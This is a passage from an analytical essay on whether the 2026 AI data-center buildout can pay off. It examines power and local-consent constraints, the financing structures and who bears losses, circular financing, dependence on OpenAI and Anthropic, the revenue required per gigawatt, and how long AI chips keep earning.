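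Electricity is the most common obstacle. A large campus needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, and the utility has to confirm that the grid can supply it. IDC called power generation and grid capacity the main bottleneck for opening data centers in major markets. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* describes two finished facilities in Silicon Valley that sat idle because the local utilities could not connect them. Axios reports that shortages of grid equipment add to the wait.

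Chips and memory are also scarce. Klein (2026) finds in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that companies further up the supply chain are investing more in response. The added investment should eventually ease the shortage, but new chip factories take years to build.

All the parts have to arrive at about the same time, which makes delays expensive. If the $5.6 billion of equipment for the 200-megawatt campus lasts five years, each quarter it sits without electricity uses up about $280 million of its value.

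All five hyperscalers say that supply, rather than a lack of customers, is holding them back, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise of the Neoscalers* (2026). They have an interest in telling investors this, but there is some evidence for it. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in a year while its backlog of signed orders nearly quadrupled, GSFM reports.

### Local opposition

The main evidence for Benaich's point about local consent is that local governments passed 173 moratoriums on data centers in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. A moratorium is usually a temporary ban on new projects that gives officials time to write rules.

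Other counts also show a rapid increase. At the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported over 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. Less than six weeks later, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 500 towns and counties were blocking or restricting data centers. These counts may use different definitions, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea of the pace.

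The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of how much capacity they affect, because a ban in a village where nobody planned to build counts the same as a ban in a county with a gigawatt project. The US has more than 3,000 counties and about 19,500 cities, towns and villages, so developers turned away from one place can often look elsewhere. Finding another site may be getting harder, though. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project.

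The value of affected projects is a better measure of the damage. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Consent Constraint* (2026), Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly equals the total for all of 2025. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. But the $130 billion includes projects that are only delayed, not canceled. Benaich warned in 2025 that an earlier figure of $64 billion likewise didn't mean all the money was permanently lost.

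Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley finds local opposition to data center projects grows faster than their size. If so, it could be a bigger problem for training than for inference, which companies can spread over many smaller sites.

Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* that, after the November vote, Bloomberg Economics counted 46 local ballot measures that had passed or were on track to pass, and that at least 17 measures were outright bans on large data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. Rike and Buchanan still expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 and think the uncertainty begins in 2028. That seems right, since most of what will open in 2027 must already be under construction.

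### Why hardware is hard to assign to training or inference

Benaich's argument is about inference, but the capex figures also include spending on training, and there is no reliable way to separate the two. Most AI chips can do either job. A lab can serve customers during the day and train models on spare chips at night, or train a model on a new cluster and later run it there. Abilene did both kinds of work from early on. SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data center to train its own models, and since May 2026 has leased it to Anthropic, which can use it for either purpose.

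Some work doesn't fit into either training or inference, such as generating text during a reasoning model's training. Meta also runs models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, which is inference but doesn't produce tokens that customers buy.

Published estimates of inference's share of computing differ. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a projection that inference will make up 65% of all AI computing in 2026, close to Activant Capital's figure of two thirds. Alvarez & Marsal puts inference at just over 40% of installed computing power, but expects it to account for more than 75% of future demand.

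These estimates could all be correct if they measure different things. Suppose a company assigns 60 of its 100 chips to inference and 40 to training. It needs enough inference chips for the busiest hour, so on average they are busy half the time, while the training chips are busy 95% of the time. Inference then has 60% of the installed chips but 30 ÷ (30 + 38) = 44% of the busy chip time. Its share of the arithmetic would be even lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

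SiliconANGLE also reports that GPT-4 cost about $150 million to train and an estimated $2.3 billion to run over two years, which makes inference 94% of the total. That share can't be applied to the whole industry's capex because it covers one successful model, and labs also spend training money on experiments, failed attempts and models that never earn much.

If inference uses between 40% and 65% of AI computing, roughly $220–360 billion of the four hyperscalers' $550 billion for AI would go to inference. Even this wide range depends on companies dividing their new chips the same way as their existing ones. Companies often decide how to use a chip only after it arrives, and they can reassign it later.

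## Who finances the data centers and who bears the losses

Benaich lists financing first among the things that more AI requires, before construction and local consent. PyTorchKR's digest pairs that line with the $733 billion that four hyperscalers are investing in 2026. The total doesn't show where the money comes from, and a growing share comes from outside the companies.

### Why cash flow is no longer enough

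Operating cash flow is what a business collects from customers minus what it pays for running costs such as staff, electricity and taxes. A company can build data centers without borrowing as long as its operating cash flow exceeds its capital expenditure (capex). Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend over $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

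Companies need outside money even before capex reaches that level, because they also pay dividends and buy back shares. From January to early June 2026, the same five raised $255 billion by selling bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Arete Research, a London firm that analyzes technology companies, expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, according to Saxena (2026) in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. That is about $600 billion more than it expects their underlying businesses to generate in cash over the same period. Those businesses would therefore pay for two thirds of the spending, and investors and lenders would have to supply most of the rest.

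For 2026 alone, Arete's figures are slightly less severe than Van Nieuwerburgh's, with capex using nearly all of the cash flow instead of exceeding it. The most likely reason is that Arete leaves out Oracle, which depends much more on outside money. Oracle expects net capex of roughly $70 billion in fiscal 2027 and plans to raise about $40 billion of new debt and equity to help pay for it, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

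The $1.8 trillion looks low. If Arete's period starts with 2026, the four companies' $733 billion for this year leaves less than $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 together, so annual spending would have to fall by more than a quarter. Either the period starts later or Arete counts capex more narrowly, which makes the $600 billion gap hard to compare with other forecasts.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast for the next two years. The credit rating agency expects all six companies it covers (Van Nieuwerburgh's five and SpaceX) to spend more on capex than they generate in operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and it doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028. The forecast recovery therefore depends partly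 on an assumption about demand, which lenders are unsure about.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US buildout will need $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the country's canal, railroad, electrification or highway booms took. But the real need could be much smaller, because the estimate assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of US data centers by 2032, eight times the 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide in September 2026.

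Capital is scarcer in some other countries. Saudi Arabia's planned data centers need more debt than its banks can supply, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026).

### Who owns the data center and who owes the debt

A hyperscaler that pays cash owns its data center and bears any loss itself. Under other financing arrangements, one company (the tenant) may use the data center while another owns it and owes the debt.

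| Way of paying | Who owns the data center | Who owes the debt | Who loses if the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | The hyperscaler | There is none | The hyperscaler's shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | Its shareholders, and bondholders only if the whole company cannot pay |
| Lease | A landlord | The landlord | The tenant until the lease ends, then the landlord and its lenders |
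| Joint venture | A company that the hyperscaler and outside investors own together | Usually the joint venture | Both owners, then the lenders |
| Special-purpose company | A company that exists only to own the project | That company | Its investors, then its lenders |
| Private credit | The borrower, often a developer or special-purpose company | The borrower | The borrower's owners, then the fund that made the loan |
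| Securitization | Usually a special-purpose company that holds many buildings or leases | That company, to the buyers of its bonds | Its owners, then the holders of the riskiest bonds, then the others |

A single project can combine several kinds of financing. A joint venture might own a campus through a special-purpose company, which borrows from a private credit fund and later issues securitized bonds to repay the loan.

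When a hyperscaler sells ordinary bonds, the buyers have a claim on the whole company. If one of Alphabet's data centers stands empty, Google's advertising business still pays the interest. This makes bonds a cheap way to borrow, but the debt appears on the company's own balance sheet, where investors can see it.

Hyperscalers rent data center capacity from property developers and from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing. In the six months to March 2026, hyperscalers signed leases for neocloud capacity that could be worth more than $100 billion, according to the research firm BNEF. Most of these leases last five years, much less than the life of the assets. The neocloud uses the signed lease to borrow money for construction, and when the lease ends it has to find new customers at the market price at the time.

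Neoclouds are often tenants too. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* warns that they are taking a growing share of data center space, although their finances are nothing like those of the hyperscalers that lenders have in mind when they judge the sector. If a hyperscaler doesn't renew its lease with a neocloud, the neocloud may still owe rent to the building's owner and may be unable to pay it.

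**Joint ventures and special-purpose companies.** Lenders to a special-purpose company normally have a claim only on that project. To reassure them, the tenant may give a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if it moves out and the property is worth less than an agreed amount.

Suppose a special-purpose company pays $2.6 billion for the building and power equipment of a 200-megawatt campus. It borrows 80%, or $2.08 billion, and investors put in the other $520 million. The tenant leaves when the company still owes $1.8 billion, and the empty campus sells for $1.5 billion. The investors lose their $520 million and the lenders lose $300 million. If the tenant had guaranteed a value of $1.8 billion for the campus, it would have paid the missing $300 million and the lenders would have lost nothing. If the company had borrowed only half the cost, the sale would have repaid the lenders in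 full without a guarantee.

Van Nieuwerburgh worries about this kind of debt because an individual project can carry a lot of it while the hyperscaler's own reported debt stays low. The paper's main case study is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for the campus, owned 80% by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. Meta rents the campus from the venture. The initial lease is for only four years, but leaving early could be expensive because Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation.

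**Private credit** funds also lend directly to borrowers, using money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors. They can agree to unusual terms that banks or bond investors would refuse, usually at a higher interest rate. But in December 2025 one such lender, Blue Owl, pulled out of talks to help finance a $10 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report described in *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

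In a **securitization**, a company pools the rent from many properties and sells bonds that the rent will repay. The bonds come in layers, and the safest layer is paid first. Suppose ten data centers each have one tenant paying $10 million a year in rent, and each year the safe bonds are due $70 million and the risky bonds $30 million. If two tenants leave, the rent falls to $80 million, so the safe bonds are paid in full and the risky bonds get $10 million. If five tenants leave, the risky bonds get nothing and even the safe bonds fall $20 million short.

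Pooling works well when tenants leave for unrelated reasons, but tenants that all depend on demand for AI are likely to leave at the same time.

According to Capacity, Morgan Stanley puts the sector's off-balance-sheet obligations at close to $1.65 trillion. Some of that is probably not borrowed money, since such obligations can include rent on unfinished buildings. The total is more than twice the four hyperscalers' capex for 2026, so their reported debt leaves out much of what they have promised to pay.

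### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier's sales rise, but some of that revenue is money it provided.

In 2026, Amazon invested in Anthropic in return for a stake, and Anthropic agreed to buy computing from Amazon's cloud business. SoftwareSeni puts the investment at $25 billion, and Opus.pro's *AI Infrastructure News* (2026) reports that the computing deal is worth $100 billion over ten years. Amazon then has to build data centers and fill them with chips, which it records as capital expenditure. As Anthropic uses the computing, it pays Amazon, which records the payments as cloud revenue. If Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of Amazon's stake.

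If Anthropic spends the $100 billion evenly, it will pay Amazon $10 billion a year. Amazon's $25 billion would cover the first two and a half years, and the remaining $75 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

In this case the customers can probably pay, since Anthropic's yearly revenue is now several times that $10 billion. The same contract would have looked much riskier in 2025, when Anthropic's full-year revenue was less than $5 billion.

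Nvidia does this on a larger scale. It has committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in 2026, Stan reports, and has used its own balance sheet to help customers buy its chips, most visibly OpenAI. Its high margins make such deals attractive. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue, so it has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a $10 billion stake. If the lab fails, Nvidia has to write off the stake but is only $2.5 billion out of pocket. (When chips are scarce the true cost is higher, because Nvidia could have sold them to someone else for cash.)

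Whether circular financing is a problem depends on what the customer would have done without it. Sometimes the financing only brings demand forward. A lab with fast-growing sales might be able to afford 100,000 chips in 2028, and a loan from the supplier lets it buy them in 2026. The supplier sells about the same number of chips overall, but more of them in 2026 and fewer in 2028. Investors can still lose money if they expect sales to stay at the 2026 level, or if the supplier has built factories on that expectation.

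In the worse case, circular financing creates demand that would not otherwise exist. The lab's customers never pay enough to cover the cost of the chips, no outside lender would have financed them, and chip sales stop as soon as the supplier stops funding them.

Two reasonable tests for telling these cases apart are whether the customer's own sales can cover its purchases and whether outsiders will lend to it on similar terms without a guarantee from the supplier. Anthropic now does well on the first. OpenAI is harder to judge because its sales are large enough that much of its demand for computing is clearly real, but it still spends about twice what it earns. Nvidia's support for OpenAI probably fits both cases in part.

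In August 2026, Nvidia announced that it would work with outside lenders (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) on financing vehicles worth more than $500 billion. Stan reads this as an admission that there is a limit to how much Nvidia will underwrite alone. If these firms risk their clients' money, that is some evidence that they expect real demand, though weaker evidence if Nvidia promised to absorb the first losses. Benaich's failed 2023 prediction of debt funds for AI chips now seems to have been about two years early.

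Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the person behind many of these deals, resigned on 12 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, asks how much of the US expansion depended on investors' belief that Huang could keep it going. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*, labs and neoclouds could find it considerably harder to pay for their plans if Huang's successor is more selective, and hyperscalers might eventually cut theirs. If Nvidia pulls back and its customers keep buying with money from other sources, its financing was mostly bringing demand forward, while a wave of canceled orders would suggest that the financing was creating demand.

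### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

A tracker of signed contracts for AI computing counts $1.57 trillion in total, including contracts whose value is only an upper limit. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of this and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, or 89% between them, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has only $70.9 billion. (Anthropic's own filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, so the tracker probably leaves some out.)

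Three suppliers hold most of these contracts. Oracle has about $300 billion in contracts, all from OpenAI. Microsoft also has about $300 billion, mostly from OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs together.

Cloud companies report the value of signed orders they have yet to deliver, known as backlog or remaining performance obligations. At the start of 2026, OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). That is about $281 billion. Microsoft's backlog has since grown to $678 billion, and OpenAI still accounts for nearly half, according to Tunguz, who adds that OpenAI pays for its commitments with investors' money, not profits. Moadel (2026) reports in *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* that Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September. If that still includes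 all of OpenAI's $300 billion in orders, OpenAI makes up about 45% of Oracle's backlog too.

The cloud business's heavy dependence on two customers is much more worrying for the new data centers than for the existing business. MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large cloud contracts, finds it implausible that two labs could distort such a large industry. This is a fair point about current sales, as Microsoft has plenty of other business and its backlog grew 25% even excluding OpenAI. But backlog measures future sales, and companies are building data centers now to deliver them.

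The contracts also differ in how easily the labs can get out of them. About $442 billion of Anthropic's contract value is non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic must pay even for computing it doesn't use. It can end those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's $730 billion is non-cancelable.

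Investors already treat the suppliers as a bet on OpenAI. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3% on 8 October, after the Financial Times reported the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's two run-rate figures. It does not claim that the news caused the falls. The gap came only from OpenAI's method of counting sales, and OpenAI had lost no business, so a real drop in its revenue would presumably do more damage.

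Some suppliers could withstand losing a lab as a customer much better than others. Cape Fear Advisors compares the labs' largest commitments with their suppliers' yearly revenue and finds a ratio of 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for the neocloud Nscale. A company like Nscale would have almost no other income to pay its lenders if the contract fell through.

### What protects the lenders

The strongest argument for these arrangements is that rich companies back many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing through hyperscalers, which have excellent credit. If OpenAI stops paying Microsoft, Microsoft still has to pay its landlord and can afford to. Van Nieuwerburgh agrees that tenants like these make the projects possible to finance. The protection is much weaker when the tenant is a neocloud, and it ends when the lease does unless the tenant has guaranteed the building's value.

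Customers sometimes carry the risk from the start. Aesop Academy reports that most of Oracle's backlog comes from large AI contracts in which customers either paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. If one of these customers leaves, Oracle has an empty building but doesn't lose the price of the chips, which make up most of a data center's cost.

Hyperscalers can also slow their spending. About two thirds of Microsoft's capex goes to processors, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, has said the company can buy fewer of them if demand changes, according to Tunguz. That limits future losses, but not losses on finished buildings or chips Microsoft has already bought.

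Long-term contracts also protect suppliers, as long as the customer can pay. A non-cancelable contract stops Anthropic from leaving while it can afford to stay. If a lab runs out of money, its supplier becomes one of many creditors. By then computing would probably be cheap and other tenants hard to find, because the lab's failure would most likely be part of a wider fall in demand.

The last argument is that more investors are sharing the risk. A pension fund with 1% of its money in data center loans can survive losing all of it, whereas a developer with a single campus may not survive losing its tenant. But Van Nieuwerburgh points out that when several funds, banks and bondholders depend on the same few tenants, they will tend to lose money at the same time, and the layers between them make it hard to predict who will lose most. S&P Global Ratings also says the growing use of joint ventures,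 special-purpose companies and guarantees is complicating its credit analysis.

Cloud Wars, a commentary site that defends the cloud companies' spending, argues that nobody judges legendary companies by how well they manage risk. Shareholders may well agree, because they get the profits if AI demand keeps growing. Lenders don't agree, because a fund that lends $100 at 7% interest gets $7 a year however successful the data center is. If it loses $35 on one such loan, it needs a full year's interest from five others to make up for it.

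## Whether revenue can cover the investment

In the launch essay, Benaich calls demand for AI "gigantic" and compares companies that sell inference to people rushing to a waterfall with empty buckets. That picture is optimistic, but Benaich doesn't say whether the spending on data centers will pay for itself, or estimate the return on the investment or how long the equipment will last.

Two of the nine predictions for 2027 bear indirectly on whether revenue can cover the investment. The first is that after a month of work for customers, an agent will have learned enough to fail half as often on new tasks, even though its underlying model stays the same. Customers would then waste less money on failed attempts and would probably delegate more. The second is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing, which would give labs a reason to buy more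 computing for research. The 2025 edition addressed revenue more directly, predicting that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on AI agent advertising would reach $5 billion. The State of AI Report scorecard lists this prediction as a miss, so at least one new source of income has grown more slowly than Benaich expected.

The investment pays off if four premises hold:

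1. Customers keep paying for more AI.
2. Each unit of computing brings in more than its full cost.
3. The equipment keeps earning for long enough to repay its price.
4. Customers use the new capacity when it opens.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capex. That seems too strong for any single year's spending, since these firms have large older businesses and can slow their spending. It is more plausible if they keep increasing capex for several years.

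### Why dividing capex by revenue misleads

The four hyperscalers' $733 billion of capex is seven times the labs' $105 billion run rate, so the industry appears to spend $7 to earn $1. In *The 12x Bet on AI*, Tunguz (2026) calculated in March that hyperscalers were spending $12 on new capacity for every $1 of AI revenue, and that revenue would have to grow fivefold within five years to justify the spending.

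The ratio of capex to run rate alone doesn't show whether revenue will cover the investment, because capex buys assets that last for years, while a run rate covers one year of sales. A landlord who pays $1 million for a building that earns $100,000 a year has a ratio of ten, and may do very well if the building stands for 50 years. Someone who pays $1 million for a machine that earns the same amount also has a ratio of ten, but loses $700,000 if the machine wears out in three years.

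The two figures also cover different businesses. About a quarter of hyperscalers' capex is not for AI, and some of the rest supports Meta's advertising or Google's search engine, which earn money that isn't in the $105 billion. The run rate leaves out every AI company except OpenAI and Anthropic. It also dates from August, while much of the 2026 capex pays for computers that will start running in 2027 or later. These differences make the investment look worse than it is. But the comparison also flatters the investment in one way, because the labs can't spend all of their revenue on data centers.

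It is fairer to compare a year of revenue with the yearly depreciation on the capex than with the full amount. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, estimates that $690 billion of capex leads to $115–140 billion of depreciation a year, which corresponds to asset lives of six and five years. Depreciation still leaves out electricity and the return that investors expect.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

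The same method works for a single data center, such as a one-gigawatt campus that costs $41 billion. In this example, two thirds of the money goes to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings and power systems that last twenty. Investors want 8% a year on the initial cost. The campus runs at full power all year, and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

| Yearly cost | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
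|---|---|---|
| Equipment ($27.3 billion) | $5.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Buildings and power systems ($13.7 billion) | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 8% return on $41 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Electricity (8.76 million megawatt-hours) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $13.6 billion |

So the owner needs about $10 billion a year before paying for staff, repairs and taxes, or $13.6 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. The 8% charge is a little high because the owner recovers part of the $41 billion each year and could use it to repay investors. Repaying the $41 billion in equal yearly installments with 8% interest, like a mortgage, would lower the yearly totals to $8.8 billion and $12.5 billion.

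Electricity is only about 5% of the total, so doubling its price would add $0.5 billion a year. Delays matter more than the price of power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate from their own financial model that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. They conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner.

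By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a gigawatt powers about 420,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The owner needs to charge about $2.70 per chip-hour if customers rent every chip for every hour of the year, and about $3.90 if they rent the chips 70% of the time. If the chips also last only three years, the required price rises to about $5.30.

The four hyperscalers' estimated $550 billion of AI spending in 2026 would pay for about 13.4 such gigawatts, which would need to earn $134 billion a year. The owners of the computers must receive that amount, and final customers must pay more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. If that is typical, customers would have to spend about $230 billion a year on AI to support the hyperscalers' 2026 investment, or about $310 billion if the equipment lasts three years. Advertising and other uses will cover some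 of this, so the amount required is probably lower.

### Whether customers will pay enough

In June 2026, Exponential View put generative AI's annual revenue run rate at $175 billion. Reaching the $230 billion a year needed to cover 2026's spending would take growth of only 31%, which the industry may already have achieved. But revenue also has to cover the computers the hyperscalers already own and those they will keep buying. If they spend as much on AI every year as in 2026, and equipment lasts five years, they will eventually own about five years' worth of equipment, and customers would have to pay about $1.15 trillion a year. AI revenue would have to grow by about 46% a year to reach that from $175 billion in five years.

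That is far slower than recent growth. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, yet OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and Anthropic's grew even faster. Smaller companies are growing quickly too, according to preliminary second-quarter data from Standard Metrics that Benaich cites on companies with annualized revenue of $1–20 million. Among those built around AI, a company growing faster than three-quarters of its group grew 256% in a year, compared with 90% for its equivalent among companies that had added AI to existing software. Many of these companies buy their models from the labs, so adding their sales to the labs' revenue would count some money twice.

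The strongest objection is that most customers don't yet know whether AI is worth what they pay. *The State of AI, 2026* (Alberto, 2026) argues that the industry's survival depends on turning run rates into stable revenue, and that businesses are still somewhere between being impressed by AI and questioning the bill. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

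Those firms could become customers later, or they could have good reasons not to. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects that they will. In an interview in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he sorted companies into those whose productivity has fallen because they hired people to explore AI before they knew how to use it, a majority that has not really adopted it, and perhaps 10% that have made large gains. He thinks the others will learn from experience. If so, demand could grow for years even without better models. But OpenAI's run rate seems to have stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, so it is not safe to assume that every lab will grow 46% a year.

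Revenue also has to exceed the cost of the computing behind it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that computing spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore earns much more revenue per dollar of computing than it did in 2025. In the latest quarter, however, its computing costs grew faster than its revenue (77% compared with 47%), partly because it had to rent computing at short notice.

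Falling prices are the bigger danger to this margin. A campus built in 2026 keeps the same chips for years while competitors open campuses with newer ones. Better software can get more tokens out of the old chips, and better models can make each token more valuable, but the owner's income still falls if token prices drop faster than these gains can offset. A full data center can't make up the loss by selling more computing, even if lower prices increase total demand (the Jevons argument).

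### How long AI chips keep earning

Companies choose how many years to spread the cost of a server over. The large cloud companies extended this period from three or four years to about six between 2020 and 2023. They did so before the wave of AI spending, when they could move aging servers to less demanding work, and AI chips may be harder to reuse. theCUBE Research notes that Amazon uses five years for servers and that Microsoft discloses only a range of two to six years for equipment. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four, according to *GPU Useful Life*.

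Depreciating the one-gigawatt campus's equipment over four years gives an annual expense of $6.8 billion, compared with $4.6 billion over six years. The choice changes reported profit by about $2.3 billion a year but doesn't change how much cash the company has.

**Physical life.** Many skeptics say that AI chips last one to three years. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributed this estimate to an unnamed Google architect, who thought a heavily used chip would last three years at most. The article also cited data from Meta, which recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100 chips. At that rate, about 9% of working chips would fail each year, leaving 57% after six years. But this calculation treats every failure as a dead chip, and operators can fix some faults with a restart or a repair.

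*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the architect's remark to what looks like a service that pays insiders for interviews, which rewards them for sounding confident. Goedecke, who wrote it, prefers evidence from supercomputers such as Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled part, over 95% of the chips survived three years. The six-year survival rate there ranged from just over 60% to above 90%, depending on the chip's position. Google says it has eight-year-old chips running at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips draw more power and may fail sooner, but on this evidence most AI chips can physically last five years.

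A chip's economic life ends when it is too slow to be worth running, even if it still works. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that rapid technical progress limits useful life to one to three years, and that current accounting may therefore overstate the industry's long-run sustainability by a factor of two. Princeton CITP's follow-up, *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), looks for evidence in rental prices, which should stay high if customers want older chips. By December 2025, the rent for an H100 had fallen 70% from its peak, to $2.10 an hour, and an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, and that resale prices dropped sharply when supply improved.

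These rents are bad for anyone who bought at the peak, but they don't show that old chips are worthless. Princeton CITP says a chip's value approaches zero when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth. An A100 draws about 400 watts. Even if the rest of the server and cooling double that, electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about 5 cents an hour, far below an hourly rent of $1.35.

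Renting an A100 also cost 64% as much as renting an H100, although the A100 does arithmetic only about a third as fast. One likely reason is that memory speed often limits inference, and the larger version of the A100 moves data from memory about 60% as fast as the H100. The growth of inference may therefore be keeping older chips in use longer.

Scarce electricity shortens the useful life of chips. Goedecke cites a comparison in which a newer B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times the work, so a company that can't get more electricity has a good reason to replace A100s that still work. Useful life also depends on market conditions, and it might even get longer in a downturn, when more companies keep their old chips because they can't afford replacements.

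Benaich's data on research papers suggest that chips age slowly. Air Street Press (2024) found that Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was the chip that AI papers cited most until the A100 overtook it in 2023. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 15,327 citations of the A100 this year, about the same as in 2025 and more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Citations of the V100 are down 34%. But papers appear well after the experiments, and university researchers often use whatever chips they can afford, so the data show that old chips are still useful, not that they earn a commercial rent. According to the State of AI Report, the index had also noted by October that operators were retiring several A100 fleets. These retirements suggest that not every chip has a long life, but they don't contradict Amazon's statement, since other companies own those fleets.

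Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the computing power of all Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction. This doesn't show that old chips are being retired, because the total grows about 2.3-fold a year and an old generation's share would shrink even if every chip kept running.

A single number of years also doesn't show how a chip's earnings change over its life. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If rents for a given amount of computing fall at the same rate, a chip would earn 67% as much in its second year as in its first, 45% in its third and 20% in its fifth. It would earn 81% of its five-year income in the first three years. Three years at this rate would lower rents by about 70%, which matches the fall in H100 rents.

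If the one-gigawatt campus's equipment lasts five years and its earnings fall this way, the campus has to bring in about $14.2 billion in its first year to give investors an 8% return, but only $4.4 billion in its fifth. With a three-year life, it would need $16.6 billion in the first year. The required revenue differs less between the two lifespans than it does in the table because the last two years earn so little. Falling rents are therefore a bigger problem for investors than the date the chips are switched off.

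A new campus might be able to charge that much. A GB300 moves data from memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so it might rent for about $5 an hour at December 2025 prices. At that rate, the campus would reach $14.2 billion if customers rented its chips about 77% of the time, which is possible but leaves little room for error. The $14.2 billion still excludes staff and repairs. The estimate is also rough, because rents have changed since December and large customers pay less under long contracts.

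Borrowing adds to the danger because equal loan payments don't shrink when rents fall. A campus can be profitable at first and later unable to pay its lenders. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* warns that a neocloud could run short of cash if it borrows on a six-year schedule and its revenue drops after three years.

Exponential View finds that industry-wide AI revenue only about matches the depreciation of AI hardware. According to *New Data Suggests AI Investments Are Starting to Pay Off*, this estimate uses data on more than 1,000 companies and assumes that chips last six years. The same source cites H100 rental prices as evidence that older chips hold their value. If chips lasted five years, the same revenue would cover about 83% of depreciation, and if they lasted three, about half.

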